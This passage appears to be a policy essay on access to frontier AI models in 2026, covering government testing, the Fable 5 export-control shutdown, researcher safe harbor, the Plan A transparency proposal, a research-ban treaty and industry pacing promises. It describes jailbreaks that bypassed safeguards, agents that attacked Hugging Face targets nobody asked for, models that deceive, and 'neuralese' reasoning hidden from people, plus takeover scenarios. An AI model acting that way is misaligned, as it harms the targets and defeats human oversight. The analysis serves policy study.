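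The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing funded far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had reportedly scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

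The UK AI Security Institute tested the model, and its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls it a step up from earlier models. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), while many organisations take weeks to install a fix. I think this gap justified a temporary restriction, even though Anthropic's claim about finding flaws has less support.

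### Four kinds of access

People who argue about "access" to a model can mean quite different things. The table describes the position in late 2026.

| Kind of access | Who decides | Main rules | Conduct it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Voluntary US framework | Developers fix weaknesses before release |
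| Early use by defenders | The developer, sometimes with the US government | Voluntary US framework | Software makers fix flaws before attackers find them |
| Protected access for independent researchers | The developer | EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Developers make claims that outsiders can check |
| General or open-weight availability | The developer, unless a government intervenes | Risk and disclosure duties in the EU and California, US export controls | Developers face public scrutiny and competition |

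### Government testing before release

The American process is based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on May 21, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

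This process covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that could help make a biological weapon or automate AI research would not qualify on that basis alone.

Officials finished the detailed framework by August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria. It also quotes Jessica Ji of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, as saying that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a national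 security risk.

OpenAI's experience in June supports her view. At the government's request, the company first offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The public got the model on July 9, after 13 days (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI complied but opposes making such previews a permanent requirement (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*). The review delayed the release, but the delay isn't evidence that the reviewers found anything to fix.

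In other cases, developers have fixed flaws that government institutes found in testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was working on, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to changes. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because government testers found a way around them. The companies chose which cases to describe, and all of these cases make the companies look responsive, so they may not be typical.

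In only a brief period of testing before the launch of Fable 5, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the result and released the model anyway. The company argued that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them widely. The decision may have been reasonable, but it shows that a developer can decide for itself how to respond to a worrying result from a government tester.

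### The export-control order

Three days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took that decision away from Anthropic by ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented.

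The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

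On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were expected to get access, but officials had not explained how they chose them. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

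The order affected a release more directly than most disclosure rules could. It took a model off the market within hours, and Anthropic built a new safeguard in response. The benefit is much less certain. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter to the company contained no specific details of the concern. The episode could also make partners hesitate to report a weakness if they fear the government will withdraw a product they depend on.

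Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but says they should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. I agree. A law could state what evidence the government needs, how severe a jailbreak must be and how a company can appeal. Without such a law, developers cannot know in advance which weaknesses will lead the government to block a release, so they have little guidance on which to fix first. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

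### Early use by defenders

Giving defenders a head start is mainly meant to change what software makers do, not what the AI developer does. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme. The executive order lets the government help developers choose partners for such programmes, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners before the order existed.

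The head start is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Anthropic says the hard part is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Its figure of more than 10,000 flaws therefore measures the results of searching and gives little indication of how many attacks the programme prevented.

Selecting who gets access is also a problem, because Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it has given access to. In October it replaced Glasswing's selection of partners with a larger programme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to organisations it has vetted (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

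### Protection for independent researchers

Anthropic gave Glasswing partners access to the model so they could secure software, not so they could check its claims about the model. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a sceptic who objected that the company was advertising a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". The UK institute and a few companies did test the model, but Anthropic had given them access too.

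Even researchers who can use a public model may take a legal risk by studying it. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, but researchers must make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. The company could close a researcher's account or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit to a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts.

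Such researchers have limited legal protection in the United States. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy was written for people looking for security flaws, it may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous biological advice. The June executive order makes prosecuting AI-assisted computer break-ins a priority and has no exception for research, though it applies only to access that is already illegal.

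The EU's Code of Practice offers more, promising free access and no retaliation, but the developer still has considerable say over who qualifies. After the June shutdown, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company reviews the submissions itself.

### Wide access and open weights

The best argument for wide access is that more people will find more mistakes. The Amazon researchers found their bypass despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch, and users quickly noticed that the safeguards blocked harmless work. A public model also gives outsiders a better idea of what models developers have internally. While Mythos Preview was restricted, most people could judge the state of AI only from weaker models and Anthropic's description of the stronger one.

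Restriction also concentrates power. The first Glasswing partners included several of the world's largest technology companies, which got early use of a model that was exceptionally good at programming in general, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic could defend this choice by pointing out that a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software affects far more people than one in a start-up's, but the same reasoning would favour the largest companies in every restricted release.

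An open-weight release gives the widest access, because anyone can download the model and change it. According to 高, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and strengthen cyberdefence, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few closed developers. The point about defence has some support. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a start-up, that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Defenders who cannot get into a restricted programme can run such models themselves.

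The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in an evening and later improved its classifiers, but it could have done neither if people had been running their own copies. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off its classifiers. Publishing Fable 5's weights would therefore have come close to giving everyone Mythos 5.

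Despite this, the White House told companies in August that its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. Open-weight models, at least those with strong hacking abilities, need testing before release more than closed models do, because a developer can correct a mistake in a closed model after release but not in an open-weight one. The EU's safety duties do apply to the most advanced open-weight models.

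Restricting access does not eliminate the risk of misuse either. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly gaining access to Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch. If the report is right, limiting access to carefully chosen partners did not keep others out. Each added partner makes unauthorised access more likely, which is a reason for the security requirements Anthropic introduced in June.

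For a model like Mythos, the approach Anthropic eventually took seems better than either extreme. Most people could use Fable 5 for most purposes, and defenders had two months' notice. The weakness of this approach was that no independent researchers could examine the restricted model without Anthropic's approval.

### How much of this any rule explains

Anthropic restricted the release in April almost entirely by its own choice. SB 53 required the company to publish information about its models but did not limit who could use them. The EU's Code may have encouraged caution, but it lets the company judge which risks are acceptable, and the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials, who may have encouraged it to be careful, but the executive order came two months later.

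The launch of Fable 5 on June 9 was also the company's decision. Anthropic had worked with the government on the order and let officials test the model's safeguards beforehand, but the order was a week old, its framework did not yet exist, and taking part was voluntary. A legal restriction limited access only between June 12 and June 30. It came from export controls, which the government had not used this way before, not from any of the transparency or safety laws written for frontier developers.

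## Plan A and the publication of all frontier AI research

Under current laws, developers still decide most of what outsiders learn about their research. Plan A, a proposal from a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, would make nearly all frontier AI research public as part of an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development.

The group published the plan on July 9, 2026 as a long, detailed scenario. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, describe it as what should happen, not what will. The scenario's website, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, adds that the plan's adoption is a recommendation, but the effects that follow from it are predictions. The group based those predictions on tabletop exercises and conversations with experts, and nobody has tried anything like the plan. The scenario is therefore an argument about how openness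 would change developers' conduct, not evidence that it would.

### From an agreement to superintelligence

In the scenario, the US government sees a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s and concludes that it is losing control of events. It fears that slowing down alone would let China overtake it, so in 2029 the two countries agree to slow down together. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept because China is behind and would otherwise lose the race.

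Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres, which are hard to hide. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect.

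The monitoring equipment for these sites would take one or two years to develop. It would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

The world also stops training new models for about six months in 2029. People can keep using existing models, so inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are running nothing else.

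In Plan A, training resumes under total research transparency. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models in the monitored data centres, below a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the companies pause when their AI systems roughly match the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement.

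The group doesn't want to go much slower than this. Arms agreements tend to collapse, a country that had hidden some chips would have longer to use them, and better hardware would eventually let small groups train dangerous models.

The plan also has China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where each country's centres are exposed to the other's military. If the agreement fails, both sides are supposed to lose the computing power they have added, a threat the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

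### What becomes public and what stays secret

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how publication would work. Companies would still own and operate their research data centres, where a database would hold their code, prompts, documentation and the written reasoning of their AI systems. Anyone could request material from the database, and anything released would also go into a free public archive. Members of the public could buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

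A second database, closed to everyone including the company's staff, would contain the model weights, the numbers a model computes while it runs, and some of the training data and settings. To slow the theft of weights, each data centre could send out only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. Alexander expects theft over the network to take decades, which would require far larger models or a tighter limit. The cap would be useful mainly in combination with other defences.

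The public could use the best models but not download them. The AI Futures Project opposes open weights at the frontier because users could remove the safeguards and secret projects could build on the finished model.

Customers' conversations would not become public either, but not all of them would be private. Companies would have to log what AI systems do in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and safety researchers would see those logs. Only models behind the frontier could run without any records. A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that this exception is small, since the plan caps such use worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common AI chip, while allowing up to 100 billion for use without that privacy. Governments would also have the physical means to read the traffic. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still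 work with a much larger private share. A larger share would help, but customers would still depend on governments not to abuse the equipment.

The group considered three alternatives to publishing everything and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement that allows new training.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Estimated leak of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
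| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers on site and US and Chinese auditors; others may get redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or communicate | 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research to see | Not applicable |

The group calls these figures very rough and notes that its members are not security experts. The first is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which would stay secret. The second is high because researchers still know the ideas when they go home. If the estimates are about right, trying to keep research secret would prevent less leakage than one might expect, unless the researchers were also kept from leaving.

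Filtered transparency resembles METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

### How openness could change conduct

In the scenario's best example, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities after release. This would be very valuable commercially, but it would undermine safety arguments that rely on testing a model before anyone uses it. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. After arguing, bargaining and threatening each other, the two presidents agree to ban it in both countries.

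Publication could plausibly produce the first half of this story. Today a rival or an academic would probably learn about such work only after release, if at all. The second half depends on two leaders reaching a sensible decision. According to the same critique, the agreement has elaborate mechanisms for destroying data centres but no procedure for settling disputes before that point. Kokotajlo answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. He added that even unstructured bargaining over public evidence would be better than the present situation. He may be right, but governments would want to know the procedure before they made their economies this vulnerable to each other.

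Publication should also make it harder to hide a forbidden training run. A company can guess what a small team of auditors will check, but it can't easily predict how thousands of strangers will examine the same logs, particularly when some of them work for competitors, who understand the technology and would gain from exposing a violation.

The most ambitious claim is that companies would stop racing for better algorithms because they could no longer keep them to themselves. The supplement's example is "neuralese", in which a model thinks in numbers that people cannot read instead of in words. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, which is a safety tool, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. If everyone could copy the result immediately, a company that switched would lose that tool and gain no lasting advantage.

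This reasoning holds for secret algorithms, but they are only one source of advantage. Companies still competed fiercely to build better models after OpenAI published its methods for GPT-3. They could compete on computing power, data and speed, and could do the same under Plan A unless the shared ceiling on capability stopped them. The ceiling may therefore slow the race more than publication does.

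Openness could restrain governments too. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, outsiders could not judge whether the model was more dangerous than competing models. Under Plan A, they could compare the models themselves and check whether a company or government had trained a model to secretly serve its own political interests.

The group acknowledges that total openness might make some safety work worse. A company that has to publish every result has a reason to avoid tests that could embarrass it, just as New York's surgeons had a reason to avoid cases that could hurt their records. But outsiders who bought computing time could run some of the skipped tests themselves.

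### Cotra's case from experience

Ajeya Cotra had just helped produce METR's spring risk report on four developers when Plan A came out. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) uses that work to explain why negotiated access is a poor way to study a subject that nobody understands well.

METR had to decide what argument to make about risk before it knew what the companies would tell it. Each question needed an obvious connection to the danger of AI acting against human intentions. For example, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models, which might have revealed a problem METR had not thought of. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

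For months afterwards, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had provided. Once the redactions were settled, Cotra could talk to more people, who raised many considerations the group had missed.

With total research transparency, scientists could follow any lead and discuss it with anyone from the first day. Cotra also expects rules to become easier to write. A regulator now has to anticipate every way a company might evade a rule, because it sees so little of what the company does. If outsiders could watch the research, they could object when a company broke the spirit of a vague principle.

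She had to use a questionnaire herself, so her account is good evidence of the limits of questionnaires, but it is weaker evidence for publishing all frontier AI research. METR's later work inside Anthropic went well beyond a questionnaire without requiring the company to publish its research, although outside scientists still couldn't discuss much of the evidence because of the redactions.

Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

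### Lost secrets and help for China

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would weaken property rights and reduce the incentive to invent. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that the plan's policies would dramatically cut AI companies' profits in the short run. It calls the weaker incentive to develop algorithms "a feature, not a bug", because slower progress is the aim.

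That answers Krier only for people who already want to slow down. The companies with the most to lose also have money and influence in Washington, and the group expects them to oppose the plan strongly. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, has since written that total research transparency is not essential and that Plan A could work with the filtered version. The filtered version makes the plan easier to adopt but gives up much of the effect on conduct. The group itself says that closed-door audits would leave companies with a reason to pursue neuralese and play down its dangers.

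As well as gaining algorithms, China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power, as Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Destroying the new data centres would restore most of the American lead in chips, but China would still have the algorithms.

The AI Futures Project thinks some catching up is desirable. It fears that a few companies or one government could use superintelligence to take control, and thinks this is less likely if many companies in many countries have similar systems. A country that expected to remain behind would also have little reason to sign. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination, but he would prefer a version that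 preserved more of the current balance.

### If someone cheats or the agreement fails

Publishing algorithms helps anyone running a secret project, and the plan assumes that a country might hide 1.5% of its chips. The group proposes to get most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms because, according to a reply in *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. The group estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but this depends on finding nearly all the chips with inspection methods that nobody has yet used on this scale.

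Davidson mainly objects that this answer makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Publication adds to the danger because a country that quit could immediately use every algorithm that regulators had examined and banned.

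The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. With nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage a government from acting on its threat, since it would lose its own data centres in return, along with much of its economy. It might hesitate for several days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over.

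Larsen's position allows for this criticism. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, he thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both the monitoring and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and improving software slowly, because adding data centres later is easier than persuading anyone to demolish them. That would reduce the danger of a sudden breakdown, but it would rely more on algorithms, which are what leaks to secret projects.

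### How many things have to go right

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn initially felt that "too many low probability things" had to go right for Plan A to work. He later decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that he knew of no better plan. Mowshowitz, who collected this and many other responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, adds that any detailed account of the future will include unlikely events, because the real future will too.

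This defends the scenario as a forecast. A plan needs to meet a higher standard, because each additional step that has to succeed makes failure more likely. One sceptic doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada for the stated reason that the United States could easily invade it.

The group itself gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these imply a 4 to 17% chance that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the plan, argues that a partial version would still be worth having. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, and the group has since made proposals for doing so.

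Richard Ngo, who gave the group comments on drafts, found it hard to tell which parts of the scenario are goals and which are there for realism. The distinction matters most for transparency. Regulators in the scenario ban continual learning after a vigorous public debate, but the group chose that outcome, and the same debate could end with both governments allowing continual learning because of the money at stake.

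Many critics reject Plan A's premise that superintelligence could arrive soon. If it is decades away, they argue, the plan would impose enormous burdens for little benefit, and arguments about its details are irrelevant.

### Prohibiting the research instead

Plan A allows researchers to discover dangerous algorithms but requires them to publish them, and governments then decide whether anyone may use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would prefer that nobody discover such algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, also led by the United States and China, that could halt AI progress for decades.

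It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used roughly 4 × 10^24, so the proposal would have prohibited training it. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

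A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve, because developers can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that their approach would mean forgoing useful technology, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

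A research ban would change conduct more directly than publication, but it would be harder to enforce in one respect. A few people can develop an idea on a whiteboard, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips, and researchers who broke the law would have reason to hide it. Officials would also have to decide which research was dangerous without the open scientific debate that Plan A would provide.

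The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects one to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume. It would prefer a shutdown if it thought the agreement would last and more capable AI would help little with safety. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that more capable AI would help. He expects people who rely on AI systems to solve alignment to settle on wrong answers, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce enough alarming evidence to persuade governments to stop.

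While these questions remain open, a ban on research has one clear advantage, which is that governments could lift it if it proved too strict, whereas they could not make a published algorithm secret again.

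## The 2026 promises to slow development

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both depend on governments that have not agreed to anything. In the second half of 2026, the people who build frontier AI made promises and appeals. They often talked about slowing down, but most of their firm promises concerned audits and access.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of frontier developers published in July, now has 1,386 signatures. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signers wanted the option to slow development later, not an immediate slowdown, so even someone comfortable with the current speed could sign.

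The signers argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If one developer stopped for six months, its rivals could take its customers, and the danger would hardly shrink because they would still be building the same kind of system. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

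Some of the signers run the research they were worried about. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They are among the few people who could order a pause. Their account of the competitive pressure is more credible because they know what their companies would lose by pausing.

OpenAI slowed down within weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company announced a training pause in August and moved resources to safety. So a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly and after a serious scare. But *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Sam Altman expected to launch new models soon and said the pause would affect only later ones, so OpenAI had not yet shown that it would let a rival overtake it.

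Other employees put pressure on their companies by leaving. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged. Digital Market Reports says that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Resignations can embarrass a company into acting, but the company also loses the people most likely to object next time.

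### What Anthropic promised unconditionally

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

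Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

The only unconditional part of his plan was Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, which it also called on governments to require of other frontier companies. The limits on the pace of progress and the common safety standards depended on other companies in democratic countries agreeing to them, and some of this would need government help for legal reasons. Coordination with authoritarian governments depended on those governments and on finding ways to verify that they complied.

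Anthropic could therefore keep its unconditional promise while improving its models faster than ever. Amodei acknowledged this, writing that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted the evaluators in place first because they would let outsiders verify any later promise about pace. Anthropic kept the unconditional promise in October by formalising METR's existing access.

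### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to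 develop safety standards.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signers left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

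In California, a company could still get into legal trouble over the accord. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might be liable under SB 53's ban on false statements, but one that ignored the accord and made no claims about it would not be.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

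| | Who signed or wrote it | Firm promises | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | 1,386 employees | None | Asks the US government to help create tools for pacing |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic's chief executive | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Proposes limits if rivals and governments cooperate |
| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No limit |
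| Paris Call, November 9 | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing and shared incident alerts | No deadlines or common risk limits |

The Paris Call has one advantage over the accord, in that an alert about an incident would reach people outside the company, while the accord's auditors report to the board. However, the phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call lets a signatory decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The accord's requirement for an outside auditor has no such exception.

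### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

An agreement on the pace of development might relieve the competitive pressure that the employees described, but it could also break American law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually find the agreement illegal without weighing its benefits. Agreeing to delay a technology is also legally risky. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

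Safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to train their models more slowly would probably have to make a similar argument.

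On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone are unlikely to prove an agreement. A company may lawfully slow down by itself or copy a competitor's slowdown, as long as the two haven't agreed to it. The defendants can also point out that they kept releasing better models. Even a weak lawsuit, however, gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development with rivals.

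Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about most safety work, since a company can monitor its agents or postpone a model without anyone's permission. The regular meetings under the White House accord also carry fairly little antitrust risk if the companies discuss how to test models and not how fast to build them. But Altman's answer does not address the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the industry, because competitors cannot agree to limit the pace of development without discussing it.

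Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies that the government did not intend to sue them, but it would not stop their customers from suing. Legislators could avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves, as California's SB 27 would, because obeying a law is not conspiring with other companies.

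### Whether the promises serve the companies

Many people suspect that talk of slowing down is good for business. 刘 reports that some online commenters called OpenAI's August pause a fashionable kind of marketing. Others suggested that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. The timing added to these suspicions, because investors were reportedly disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's.

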